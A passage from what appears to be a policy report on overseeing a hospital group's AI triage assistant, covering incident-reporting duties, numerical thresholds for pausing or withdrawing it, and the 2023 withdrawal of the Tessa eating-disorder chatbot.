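In health care the duty to report is fairly clear. The FDA (2025) reminded UpDoc in its clearance letter that the rules on reporting device-related harm apply. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would likely cause one if it recurred. American hospitals have ten working days to report such a death to the FDA and the manufacturer. The hospital group both makes and uses its assistant, so it would have both duties. EU device law allows 15 days to report most serious incidents and ten to report a death.

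Finance has no equivalent reporting rule for wrong answers. American banks must tell their regulator within 36 hours about a computer-security incident that seriously disrupts their services, but quoting the wrong fee to 5,000 customers would not usually qualify. British firms have a broader duty to tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to know, which could well include such an error.

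Lawyers must report errors mainly to their clients. American lawyers must tell a current client about a material error and correct false statements they have made to a court. Solicitors in England must be open with clients when things go wrong and report serious breaches to the SRA. A company that sells an unregulated legal tool has none of these duties, so a user might never learn that the tool had been misreading dates.

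Utah's contract requires Doctronic to report complaints and any harm it becomes aware of, but sets no deadline for reporting a single serious case. All of these duties begin only when somebody notices the harm, which is another reason to link the records.

### Writing the withdrawal criteria first

The group should agree on its criteria for withdrawal before the first patient uses the assistant. After launch, the people who would have to withdraw a product have usually defended it in public, and each bad week looks like an exception. Utah's contract lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but without a numerical threshold to compare the results with, officials can always put off the decision until the next monthly report.

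Each serious harm deserves an investigation, but the decision to withdraw the assistant should depend on how many there are and whether they have a common cause. The board accepted up to 4 missed cases a month, which means about ten seriously harmed patients a year. If any serious harm led to withdrawal, an assistant performing exactly as approved would trigger the rule almost monthly, and everyone would return to a telephone line that harms more people.

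If linked records reveal three-quarters of misses, an assistant at its limit will have about 3 known misses a month. The group could pause it at 8 in a month, which an assistant at its limit would reach by chance only about once in seven years. Eight known misses also suggest about 11 in total, close to the 12 that the telephone line would miss, so the assistant has by then lost its advantage. To catch a slower decline, the group needs a second rule, such as a board meeting after 15 known misses in three months, which would detect a doubling of the miss rate about 80% of the time.

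| What happens | What the group does |
|---|---|
| Alerts stop reaching nurses | The assistant closes automatically and shows the telephone number |
| Two misses with the same cause in a month | A fixed rule sends those symptoms to a nurse until the developers fix the fault |
| 15 known misses in three months | The board meets within a week and can restrict the assistant to one hospital |
| 8 known misses in a month | The medical director pauses the assistant the same day |

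The nurse in charge at night should also be able to pause the assistant without asking anyone. The assistant should restart only when the group has found the cause and the corrected version has passed the tests.

The US National Eating Disorders Association had to withdraw its chatbot, Tessa, in 2023 without this kind of preparation. Tessa was designed to give prewritten advice on preventing eating disorders. In May an activist published replies in which it recommended counting calories and cutting up to 1,000 a day, which is dangerous advice for its users. Monitoring had not caught the fault. The association took Tessa down almost at once. The company that ran the chatbot had earlier added generative AI to it, and the association said nobody had told it about the change.

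The association was also about to close its human helpline, so people who lost the chatbot had little to go back to. The hospital group could end up in the same position if it cuts its telephone nurses once the assistant is popular. If half of the 20,000 monthly conversations became ten-minute phone calls, they would take about 1,670 hours a month, or roughly ten full-time nurses. The group needs to be able to find those nurses at short notice, or the medical director will be unable to use her power to switch the assistant off.

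Restricting a product is often enough, without withdrawing it. Utah removed one drug from the list Doctronic could renew and kept the rest of the pilot running. The state did not publish the reason, so other companies renewing the same drug can't tell whether they have the same problem.
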